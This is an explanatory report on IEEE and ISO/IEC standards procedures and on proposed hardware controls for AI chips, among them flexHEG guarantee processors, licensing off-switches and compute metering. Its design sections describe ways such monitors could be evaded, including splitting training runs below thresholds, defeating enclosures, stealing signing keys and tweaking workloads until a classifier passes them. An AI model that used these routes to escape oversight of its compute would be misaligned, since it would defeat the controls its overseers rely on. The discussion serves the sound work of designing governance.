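# Standards for hardware-enforced AI constraints: the state of IEEE and ISO work

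## What a hardware-enforced constraint is, and how IEEE and ISO make a standard

A hardware-enforced constraint limits what an AI system may do, or what anyone may do with a chip, through a physical component that the system's own software cannot alter. Some researchers want such limits in the processors that train and run AI systems. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would add a module to each AI accelerator to check and enforce agreed rules on its use. For a chip maker in one country and a regulator in another to understand a limit the same way, someone has to write down what the limit is, how to test it and who may change it.

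Such documents are technical standards. The three organisations that matter most here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and IEEE, an engineers' professional association whose standards arm is the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). ISO and IEC run their information technology work through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI, and SC 27 handles security and privacy.

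### One motor, four kinds of limit

Suppose a factory machine has a stop button wired into the line that feeds its motor. Pressing the button forces two contacts apart, which cuts the current. The machine's control program can also stop the motor when it reads a stop command. Normally the two have the same effect. But a crash, a bug or an edit to the program can disable the stop command, while none of these can close the button's contacts again.

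Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes an emergency stop as a safety function that a single human action starts. A "category 0" stop immediately removes power from the machine's actuators, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest in a controlled way. According to a summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the button to open the contacts directly and latch mechanically. The standard also specifies how the constraint is lifted. The stop must hold until someone resets it by hand at the place where it was triggered, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one.

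If a neural network replaced the control program and had learned from examples to slow the motor when a person comes near, it would usually do so. A language model's trained refusal to help with a dangerous request is a similar limit. Training makes the refusal likely, but further training or an unusual prompt can make it less likely. The factory may also have a policy against running the machine at night. That limit depends on a document and people's habits, and management can change it in an afternoon.

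Hardware constraints are firm but crude. An open contact cuts the current whether the motor is crushing a hand or lifting a weight off one. An ethical constraint, meaning a limit with a moral purpose such as preventing harm or protecting human choice, can therefore be built into hardware only after someone has restated it as a condition the hardware can check. For example, hardware can check "no current while this contact is open" but not "do not injure people." Control Design classes an emergency stop as only a complementary protective measure, because it does nothing to keep people away from the hazard.

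### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance agreed by consensus within a recognised body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) lists the forces that spread nominally voluntary standards: treaties, national mandates, government procurement, market incentives and pressure to harmonise across borders.

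Emergency stops are an example of the legal route. The EU's Machinery Directive requires them on machines, according to the electrical manufacturer Eaton, and harmonised standards supply the details. Genorma (2015), a catalogue of standards, lists the European edition of ISO 13850 among the documents that support the directive. Procurement and contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A ministry can cite the standard in a call for tenders, or a company can cite it in a purchase agreement, and the resulting contract then requires the supplier to comply.

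Cihon also argues that market forces alone will not spread standards for fundamental research or other practices only distantly connected to a sale. Chips are about as directly connected to a sale as anything in AI, which favours placing a constraint there. But the buyer of a chip gains little from a lock on it, so demand would probably have to come from governments, or from firms that want to prove to each other that they are keeping an agreement.

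Whoever makes a standard binding also needs a way to check compliance. Conformity assessment means checking, by test, inspection or audit, that a product or organisation meets a standard, and ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance* presents support for such checks as one of the main uses of standards in AI policy. What a successful check proves depends on the kind of standard. A product standard covers the product itself, so a tester presses the button and measures whether the current stops. A process standard covers how people do the work, such as how engineers assess risk before they choose a stop category. A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility and reviews its own performance, so an auditor can certify a manufacturer's management system without testing the button.

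### The ISO/IEC path

A single set of procedures for ISO and IEC took effect this week, on 5 October 2026. It is the 21st edition of the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), and it replaces the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements, as ISO (2026) announced in a circular of 1 May. Older guides to JTC 1 are now wrong in places.

Each country acts through a national body, such as BSI for the United Kingdom or DIN for Germany. On each committee, a national body may be a P-member, which participates and must vote; an O-member, which observes and may comment; or neither.

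A project begins with a new work item proposal. National bodies, committees, some liaison organisations and the central management of ISO or IEC can submit one. A research group with a chip design needs one of them to submit its proposal. The committee's P-members then vote on the proposal in a ballot that lasts 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens it. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least five of the approving members nominate experts (four, in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). A working group of experts, who act in a personal capacity, then writes a working draft. When the group agrees on the text, the committee circulates it to the national bodies for comment as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks.

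The chair judges when the committee has reached consensus, which the Directives define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair and secretariat must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. If they are still in doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide whether the draft advances.

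The text then becomes an enquiry draft, and every national body in ISO and IEC may vote on it for 12 weeks, whatever its status in the committee. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it into a final draft, and the national bodies vote on that for six weeks, with no technical changes allowed. A project that has not reached this final stage within 36 months is automatically cancelled, though the deadline can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

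At both the enquiry and the final vote, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments.

In an invented ballot on a draft for constraints in AI chips, 21 of 34 P-members approve, 10 object with technical reasons and 3 abstain. Among the other countries, 6 approve and 1 objects, also with reasons. The draft passes the first test because 21 of the 31 P-member votes, or 67.7%, are in favor, which is more than two-thirds. It fails the second test, and so the ballot, because 11 of all 38 votes, or 28.9%, are negative, which is more than one-quarter. If two of the ten objecting P-members had given no technical reasons, their votes would not have counted. The draft would then have passed, with 9 negatives among 36 votes, or exactly one-quarter.

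When only P-members vote, a draft needs 75% approval because the quarter rule is stricter than the two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule matters only if votes from countries outside the committee lower the share of objections. In the invented ballot, the draft would have passed despite its ten negative votes if nine outside countries had approved it and none had objected, since the negatives would then have been 10 of 40 votes.

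Two committees can write a standard together in a joint working group, but the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) reports a 2026 management board resolution under which only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds test. If SC 42, which covers AI, and SC 27, which covers security, shared a project on constrained chips, the choice of lead committee would determine which members' votes counted towards that test.

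A failed enquiry draft can return to the committee for more work or go out again in revised form. The committee can also cancel the project, or lower its ambitions and ballot the text as a Technical Specification. That last option exists because ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, with different hurdles:

| Document | What it may contain | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard (IS) | Requirements | All national bodies; both tests above |
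| Technical Specification (TS) | Requirements, on a subject still developing or where agreement on an IS has failed | P-members; two-thirds of those voting |
| Technical Report (TR) | Information only | P-members; simple majority |

A laboratory can test a chip against a TS but not against a TR, which cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. The TS route is easier, but ISO and IEC allow competing TSs with different technical solutions, so two incompatible ways of constraining a chip could both carry the ISO/IEC name. A fourth type, the Publicly Available Specification, needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting and may adopt a text from an outside organisation. An industry consortium could use this route for a finished chip specification, though the document would have to become another type within six years or lapse.

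### The IEEE path

IEEE SA sets out its procedure in its *Standards Board Operations Manual* and *Standards Board Bylaws*. Before formal work can go far, a standards committee must submit a Project Authorization Request (PAR), which the Standards Board approves on the advice of its review committee, NesCom. A PAR is valid for four years. The committee can request an extension of one or more years, but if it doesn't ask by the deadline, the project may be withdrawn administratively.

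A working group writes the draft in meetings open to all interested parties. The draft then goes to a balloting group, which is formed separately for each standard from the people or organisations that respond to an invitation. The balloting group should have at least ten members if individuals vote and must have at least five if organisations vote. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than one-third of the group.

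The first ballot stays open for at least 30 days. For it to pass, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, abstentions must stay below 30% of returned ballots, and at least 75% of those who vote yes, or no with comments, must approve.

Comment resolution comes next and takes up much of the procedure. A subgroup must accept, revise or reject every comment, and give its reasons whenever it does not accept one verbatim. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the voters in a recirculation ballot of at least ten days, during which any voter may change their vote. Once a draft has reached 75% approval, new comments may address only the changed passages, anything those changes affect, and objections that are still open. A second review committee, RevCom, examines the record, and the Standards Board approves the standard if 75% of its voting members present agree.

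The IEEE threshold is arithmetically the same as the ISO/IEC quarter rule. The invented ballot above, with 27 approvals and 11 reasoned objections, has 71% approval and would fail at IEEE too. ISO and IEC leave abstentions out of the count, but at IEEE enough abstentions void the ballot, so a few enthusiasts cannot pass a draft that most voters feel unqualified to judge.

Under the Bylaws, the Standards Board hears appeals about procedure. It does not hear appeals about technical decisions or appeals based solely on ethical considerations. A participant who thinks a proposed constraint is morally wrong has to persuade others in the comments or take the ethical claim to a separate conduct committee.

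### Countries against individuals and firms

Each country has one vote in JTC 1 and its subcommittees, whether it has a large chip industry or none. The national body, not the experts in the working group, casts that vote after weighing the interests at home. A government that distrusts a design can press its national body to oppose it.

At IEEE the voters are either individuals, who should act on their own qualifications and experience, or entities such as companies, agencies and universities, whose representatives may vote as instructed. The choice between individual and entity voting is made at the PAR stage. Individuals must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. Entities must declare that they are not knowingly funding another voter to influence the result. If one party comes to dominate, the default remedy is to merge its votes into one.

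These safeguards do more to stop a faction from pushing a standard through than to stop it from blocking one. The IEEE cap lets one interest category hold a third of the seats. If everyone votes and that third votes no, at most 66.7% are in favour, short of the 75% a draft needs. Chip producers who disliked a constraint could block it this way, unless the Board found that they were dominating the process. At ISO and IEC, any group of countries that casts more than a quarter of the votes can also block a draft.

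Both IEEE and ISO standards can become outdated, since new attacks on a constraint will appear between editions. IEEE committees should revise their standards within ten years of approval, according to IEEE SA. Under the new ISO/IEC rules, a committee must confirm, revise or withdraw the first edition of a standard within five years.

### Four questions for every document

An existing standard may sound relevant to constrained AI hardware from its title but cover something else. Four questions can be used to check whether a standard is relevant, each with a sample answer based on the emergency stop.

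1. What object does it govern? It may be a chip, a whole AI system, a design process or an organisation. ISO 13850 governs one function of a machine.
2. Does it set testable requirements? Two competent testers should reach the same verdict on the same product. Whether a latch holds until someone resets it is a matter they can settle in a minute.
3. Does it assume an adversary? The latch and the manual reset guard against a mistaken restart. A person who wants the machine to keep running and bridges the contacts with a piece of wire is a different problem, and for a limit on AI chips that person may be the owner.
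4. Does it reach the hardware? Some documents stop at policies or at software. The emergency-stop standard goes down to the contacts.

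## The hardware designs that a standard would have to describe

The hardware constraints that researchers have proposed for AI chips exist mostly as designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and rated flexHEG, on-chip metering and hardware off-switches "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. A committee that started drafting today would therefore work from design papers. Some of these describe flexHEG, which inspects a chip's work. Others describe licensing schemes, which stop the chip or slow it drastically unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run, and which don't inspect its work.

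### flexHEG: a checker inside a sealed box

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements. Bypassing the check, even by skilled physical tampering, should leave the chip permanently useless, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the most complete technical account so far, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

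One of the design's two main parts, the guarantee processor, monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work complies with the rules. It can use the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power draw. The owner's code and data stay on the device, and only a signed certificate that the work met a given rule leaves it. The owner can show this certificate to a regulator or a rival.

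A separate processor is easier to trust than the accelerator itself. It can be small and simple, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets, so auditors can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor still needs some computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's capacity.

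The other part, the secure enclosure, keeps people from rewiring the guarantee processor or feeding it false readings. How strong it must be depends on whether the promise covers past or future use of the chips. If a developer only wants to prove what its chips did last month, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an inspector will see that someone has opened it. If a country makes a promise about next year, the enclosure has to detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can disconnect the guarantee processor. Otherwise the country could sign an agreement and disconnect the processor when it wanted to break the agreement.

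Sealing a box around an AI chip is awkward because a current chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry away. Chips also fail, and nobody can repair a chip in a box that may not be opened. Petrie and Aarne think that state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available now. The attackers' cost per device is hard to estimate, but it matters a great deal because opening one box may not be worth much if a secret training run needs thousands.

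One proposal for stronger guarantees is an interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path through which all incoming data and instructions must pass. A single chip mostly multiplies matrices and looks much the same whether it is part of a large training run or running a small job, so telling the two apart requires observing the traffic between chips, which the interlock can do. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only chips on an approved list can read it. A promising place for the interlock is the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, because third parties might be able to modify or replace the controller without redesigning the chip.

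An interlock reduces performance. It has to keep up with the accelerator, and may need an upgrade whenever accelerators get faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fastest links between chips would take about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power, compared with about 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network.

### Changing the rules by signature

FlexHEG is "flexible" because its owners can receive new rules after installation. Consumer devices already work somewhat like this. A phone, for example, accepts an update only if the manufacturer has signed it with a secret key. FlexHEG would replace the manufacturer with a group and require signatures from *k* of its *n* members.

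If seven governments hold keys and any five can approve an update, the device checks each signature against its stored list of signers and counts each listed government once. An update with five signatures, two of them from the same government, fails because it has only four valid signers. Any three governments can block an update by withholding their signatures. Different changes could require different majorities. An update could even alter the list of signers, so a group that reaches the threshold once can change who is able to outvote it later.

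Owners could choose not to install a signed rule, so Petrie and Aarne would tie updates to operating licences that expire. Each licence states the oldest version of the rules that a device may run. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but make more work for everyone, and the machines stop if a new licence doesn't arrive on time.

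Ansari rates multiparty cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", his lowest grade, and points out that nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a signatory fails to respond. Choosing the signers is harder than implementing the signature check, which takes a few dozen lines of code.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing does not require the inspection. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a chip that needs an active licence and uses it up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or turns off. Ansari summarises a version from the research institute RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its performance. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no network connection, so someone could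 carry the licence into the building on a disk.

The quickest version uses hardware that many chips already have. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed delivering it as an update to the firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. He estimated that existing AI chips could support it within a year if they can verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely while switched off. However, such a chip depends on a few existing security components, and an attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one of them.

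Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tried to remove that weakness by multiplying the check. His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip and gives each one control over some simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right. The blocks work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
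2. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant for one use only, and sends it out to whoever grants licences.
3. The licensing authority signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

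The nonce prevents an owner from saving a licence and using it twice. The public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so the chip contains no secret worth extracting. Because the chip is off by default, the authority never has to reach hardware hidden in a shielded room with a shutdown signal. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

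Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts the estimate because almost all of those transistors would be used to check signatures, leaving few for defences against physical attack. Even if those defences tripled the size of every block, the total would still be under 1.5% of the chip, so the objection is probably more about design effort than space.

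Running the licensing office may be harder than designing the hardware. To show that nonces would not repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. An attacker could unlock every chip that accepts the signing keys by stealing them, or shut those chips down permanently by destroying every copy. Petrie suggests backups, different keys for different batches, and a quorum of key holders, but someone would still have to decide who the holders should be.

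### What the designs would cost, and when they could be ready

| Design | Where the check happens | Stated time | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG, added to existing accelerators | Network controller or another add-on, in an enclosure | 2–4 years, if integration is straightforward | $10–100 million for development |
| flexHEG, built into new accelerators | The chip or its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | No separate figure |
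| Firmware licensing | Security hardware already on the chip | Within a year, on suitable chips | No figure |
| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of blocks across the chip | A coming chip generation; no date | About 0.5% of chip area |

The 3.7–7.9 years are the sum of two estimates: one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The period begins when a manufacturer starts active work. Even if one had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published, the period would end no earlier than the end of 2028, although their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. In the meantime, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

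CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives a similar estimate of 18 months to four years of effort by leading firms for a hardened security module with operating licences. These estimates are not independent, because James Petrie wrote or co-wrote all four designs in the table. No chip maker has published its own estimate to check them against. The only flexHEG hardware that Petrie and Aarne mention is a prototype that measures power use.

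They also guess how much extra cost AI developers could bear before it became a serious burden: 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% with support at the highest level.

### A rule that hardware can count

One possible rule is "no training run above 10^26 operations without a licence". The threshold has a precedent in US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report any AI system trained with more operations than that (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

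Suppose that a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. Together the chips perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second,

and they reach the limit after

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

With 100,000 chips, it would take 29 days.

When the 20,000 chips together reach the limit of 10^26 operations, each has performed only 5 × 10^21. A counter on a single chip therefore cannot detect that the run has become too large, and neither can the embedded off-switch, because its blocks count only their own operations. A licensing authority could issue allowances totaling 10^26, but that would cap everything the developer does with the chips, including answering customers' questions.

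Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count across chips. Each interlock starts a session with a new identifier and a count of zero. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a log of every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data, with a separate count for each. The receiving interlock adds any entries it lacks and keeps the higher count for any entry it already has.

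The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips exchanged only totals, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With the log, A has separate entries of 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

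Once the sum reaches 10^26, the guarantee processor checks for a valid licence and halts the work if there is none. A developer might evade this check by stopping just short of the limit, saving the partly trained model and loading it into a new run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose delaying large amounts of incoming data unless an auditor has vouched for them, which would slow this evasion but not prevent it. They calculate that with a three-month wait between runs of 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

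The rule limits something that can be counted, but two testers could still apply it differently. The example run would stop after 145 days if the meter records the operations that the chips actually perform, but after 58 days if it assumes that the chips always work at full capacity. A standard would have to specify which method to use, whether operations on short, imprecise numbers count the same as operations on long ones, and whether a later round of training on the same model adds to the old total or starts a new one.

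Even a perfect count of operations doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model above a threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. A limit fixed in the chip would gradually become a worse guide to danger, which is the best argument for including an update channel despite the political difficulties.

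### A rule that hardware cannot count

No chip-level measurement exists for the rule "do not deceive the user". If a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at eleven, the accelerator multiplies matrices to produce that sentence whether it is true, an honest mistake or a lie. Telling these apart would require knowing the timetable, what the model's internal state represents about the timetable, and what the traveller is likely to conclude. A guarantee processor could read the memory that the internal state passes through, but there is no agreed way to identify deception from it.

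Usage rules concern how much computing happens, on which chips, with what software, where, or with whose permission, while ethical rules concern what the computing does to people. A usage rule may have an ethical purpose, as the 10^26 limit does if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. But the hardware enforces only the number, so someone has to keep checking whether the number still serves that purpose.

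There is a good case for having hardware enforce only usage rules. A tester can measure how far off a counter is. A machine that judges honesty will sometimes stop an innocent user, who cannot switch it off during a dispute if it is built into the chip. Rival governments may also agree on a limit on the number of operations even if they cannot agree on what counts as deception. And a group of key holders that could send a definition of honesty to every AI chip in the world could use that power to censor.

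*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) builds this division into a scheme for governing AI agents. One part of the verifier attests facts, such as what a chip ran. Another part judges meaning, including whether the agent did harm, and people can challenge its findings. People affected by an agent contribute towards either letting it run or stopping it. The result becomes a signed licence for a certain amount of computing, under a safety ceiling that participants cannot raise. The hardware therefore receives the moral judgement as a compute limit. The scheme is only a mathematical model so far, and it excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm because a vote after the event would come too late.

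Defenders of flexHEG can reply that this boundary is too narrow. The guarantee processor runs general-purpose code, so it could do more than count. Petrie and Aarne list checks on whether training is taking place, whether it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), how long a model's chains of reasoning are, and whether developers ran safety evaluations properly. They also suggest that a language model, run locally so that no secrets leak, could review the logs for disguised violations. Everything that leaves the accelerator passes through an interlock, which could in principle hold back a chatbot's answer until a separate model had checked it for deception.

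This would be a real gain, since the model's training and prompts can't affect a checker outside the model. But the hardware would guarantee only that the checker ran and that its verdict took effect, not that the verdict was correct. Petrie and Aarne accept that someone who doesn't mind being detected could keep altering a forbidden workload until an automated classifier let it through, and the same would presumably apply to deceptive answers. A checker good enough to catch a subtle lie may also need far more computing than the half percent they want for the guarantee processor, and would then have to run on the accelerator it is checking or on dedicated secure hardware.

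A hardware standard could still use the idea by requiring that no output leave the device until a checker with a particular signature has approved it. A laboratory can test this usage rule. A separate standard for the checker should cover how often it mistakes a lie for an honest answer, using test conversations instead of test chips.

### What a standard would have to fix

A standard would first have to describe interfaces, because a guarantee processor is useless without access to the data. It would have to specify where the processor connects, what an accelerator must let it read and how it stops the work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI developers use many different chips and network layouts, so an interface designed around one company's products would leave out the rest. The Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in unit for managing servers, is one relevant model that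 data centres already have. Petrie and Aarne consider housing flexHEG there, but the module sits off the main data path and an attacker could feed it false readings more easily.

A standard has to define its measurements, as the gap between 58 and 145 days shows. Error limits are just as important. If the standard lets meters be off by 10%, the example run could stop two weeks early or late.

A standard would have to define levels of tamper resistance, because a laboratory cannot test whether a device is "tamper-proof". Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies that want to avoid fees or reporting, well-funded groups outside government, and states with their own chip laboratories. For states, he thinks it is enough that an attack leaves evidence, since opening chips one by one does not scale. A buyer would need to know which kinds of attack a certified device had been tested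 against.

The rule format is the least developed piece. Flexible rules that work on chips from several makers require a common language for describing what a cluster of accelerators is computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating this language and a system to check it would take about 20 person-years.

Finally, a standard would have to describe how updates are authorised. It can require that a device accept an update only with *k* valid signatures from a list, that the list be open to inspection, and that licences last for a stated time, but it cannot decide which governments or firms should hold the keys. It could also provide for a minimum set of rules that nobody can revoke, so that an owner always keeps some use of the chip. This guarantee might persuade nervous buyers, but if the minimum rules had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

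Licensing needs much less of this than flexHEG does. It needs only a licence format, a unit of allowance, a signature method and a defined behaviour when the allowance reaches zero, because it has no workload to interpret and no rule language. A committee that wanted to finish something within the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow would do better to start with licensing.

### Calls for a standard

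CNAS has asked for a standard twice. In January 2024, it proposed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a government working group for on-chip mechanisms and write technical standards and reference implementations for them. That December, it recommended that NIST work with industry and with bodies such as IEEE's AI Standards Committee and ISO, and build on existing standards to improve the security of AI hardware in data centres. Both documents address US policymakers, and their leading application is export controls. CNAS wants IEEE and ISO to help secure hardware on which a government could later place limits, but it does not ask them to write those limits.

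Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start instead with countries that don't trust each other. They expect a new international body would first adopt a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology. For a permanent standard, it could vet existing designs, develop a new design jointly, or have rival blocs each build an overlapping part, so that no bloc has to trust every part. They think existing software and processor designs may pass such vetting, because experts can verify logic after the fact. Enclosures are harder to verify and may have to be designed jointly from scratch.

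Atlas Computing presented flexHEG as a research concept at a 2025 standards workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, Atlas Computing argued that nobody yet knows which rules will be right, so the hardware should accept new ones through a multilateral, cryptographically secure channel. Presenting a proposal at an ITU workshop does not start a standards project at IEEE or in ISO and IEC.

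A preliminary search found no registered IEEE or ISO/IEC project on hardware of this kind. The search did not cover the two work programmes systematically, so it could have missed a recent project or one with an unexpected title.

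## IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001: standards for how organisations handle ethics

The two best-known IEEE and ISO/IEC standards on AI and ethics apply to organisations and how they work, not to machines. IEEE 7000-2021 gives design teams a procedure for turning people's values into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how a company should manage its work on AI. A firm following either standard might build a limit into hardware, or it might train its staff instead.

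### How IEEE 7000 turns values into requirements

IEEE authorised the project in June 2016 and approved the standard in June 2021, according to IEEE SA (2021), which offers the document for free. The work took a year longer than a PAR lasts without an extension. Sarah Spiekermann, the working group's vice-chair, writes in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022) that the group had 34 members and answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. Seventy-seven experts voted on publication, with 93% approval. Early on, the group decided against writing a standard mainly about AI or ethical algorithms, so the procedure applies to an insurance website as well as a robot.

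The team begins with a concept of operations, a broad description of what the system will do, where, for whom and with which other systems. Before the standard was final, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*) tried the method on a start-up that let patients talk to a general practitioner by video and get a referral to a specialist. They identified 20 stakeholders, including some who would rarely or never use the platform but could be harmed by it, such as young doctors who did not yet have the reputation to earn a good rating. The description also has to cover suppliers, because a leak by the cloud company that stores the patients' records would harm patients however well the start-up secured its own computers.

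The team then asks stakeholder representatives three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is which values the system would help or harm if people used it on a large scale. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which principles the team members consider important enough to preserve in society. If the system will operate in a culture with another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

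These questions produce long lists. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) reports that stakeholders in three case studies each identified an average of 16 to 19 values. For the telemedicine platform, students found 54 ways it could violate a value and 63 values it could promote.

IEEE 7000 does not prescribe a list of values to start from, because a list can steer people. One group of students at WU Vienna read a list that included privacy before analysing a system for tracking elderly customers around a fashion shop, and concluded that privacy was the main ethical issue. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help on the spot. An annex to the standard describes typical ethical values, but only for information.

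The team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and value qualities, which are specific forms of a core value, such as "no unauthorised recording". It adds qualities that the stakeholders missed but that the law or the philosophical literature recognises. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using seven criteria from the standard. These include that the organisation does not use people merely as a means, that its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking, and that it considers existing ethical guidelines. The fashion shop would probably then have to move privacy back up its list, regardless of what its customers said.

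The criteria don't fully determine how to rank the values, though. In the telemedicine case, the researchers laid out 14 clusters of values and recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the platform a way for doctors to help each other with difficult cases. The chief executive chose equality, which made it a service that quickly refers any patient to a specialist. The researchers expected the two choices to lead to quite different system architectures.

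For each value quality, the team next writes an ethical value requirement, which is more concrete than a value but less concrete than a circuit diagram. For consent to data processing, Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of requiring information that laypeople can access instantly and understand. They advise adding thresholds that a tester can check later. Some requirements concern staff rather than technology. For example, a shop that installs a button for summoning an assistant also needs enough assistants to respond.

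In risk-based design, the team identifies threats (anything that could stop the system from fulfilling a requirement) and chooses a control for each one. Where health or security is at stake, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend analysing in more depth how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and recording the risk that remains.

The team records all this in a Value Register, where a numbered chain links each core value to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. An engineer who wants to remove an expensive relay years later can follow the numbers back to find out whose concern led to it. An auditor can start from the values and look for any that never reached the design.

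### From human control to a stop circuit

Suppose that a company wants to sell a robot that lifts the residents of a care home out of bed. One value, human control, could pass through the process like this:

| Step | What IEEE 7000 prescribes | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Describe the system, its setting and its stakeholders | The robot lifts residents in their bedrooms; residents, carers, relatives and the maintenance firm have a stake in it |
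| Elicitation | Ask stakeholders the ethical questions and group the answers | Residents fear being moved against their will, so the team records the core value "human control" (1) and the quality "can interrupt any movement" (1.2) |
| Ranking | Rank the core values by the seven criteria | Human control comes first and speed of care fourth |
| Ethical value requirement | Write a requirement for the value quality | A resident or carer can stop the robot at any moment, with one action, within half a second (1.2.1) |
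| Risk-based design | Identify threats and choose controls | Threat: the software crashes, or an update removes the stop function. Control: a stop circuit that works without the software |
| Traceability | Record the whole chain | The circuit's entry in the register points back to 1.2.1, 1.2 and 1 |

Nothing in the middle column mentions a circuit. The team could have met the same requirement by having a carer stand next to the bed during every lift, programming a stop command, or adding a small second computer to monitor the first. IEEE 7000 allows all of these if the team can justify them. The team chose the circuit because someone thought of a bad software update. If the team had worried only about residents who can't reach the button, it could have added a second button and had the software read both.

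The 2020 account of the method does give teams a reason to choose hardware. It advises them to consider what would happen to people if a requirement failed, and to set the rigour of the control accordingly. For a machine that holds a frail person in the air, this favours the wired circuit. But each team makes its own judgement, and another could decide that a well-trained carer is enough.

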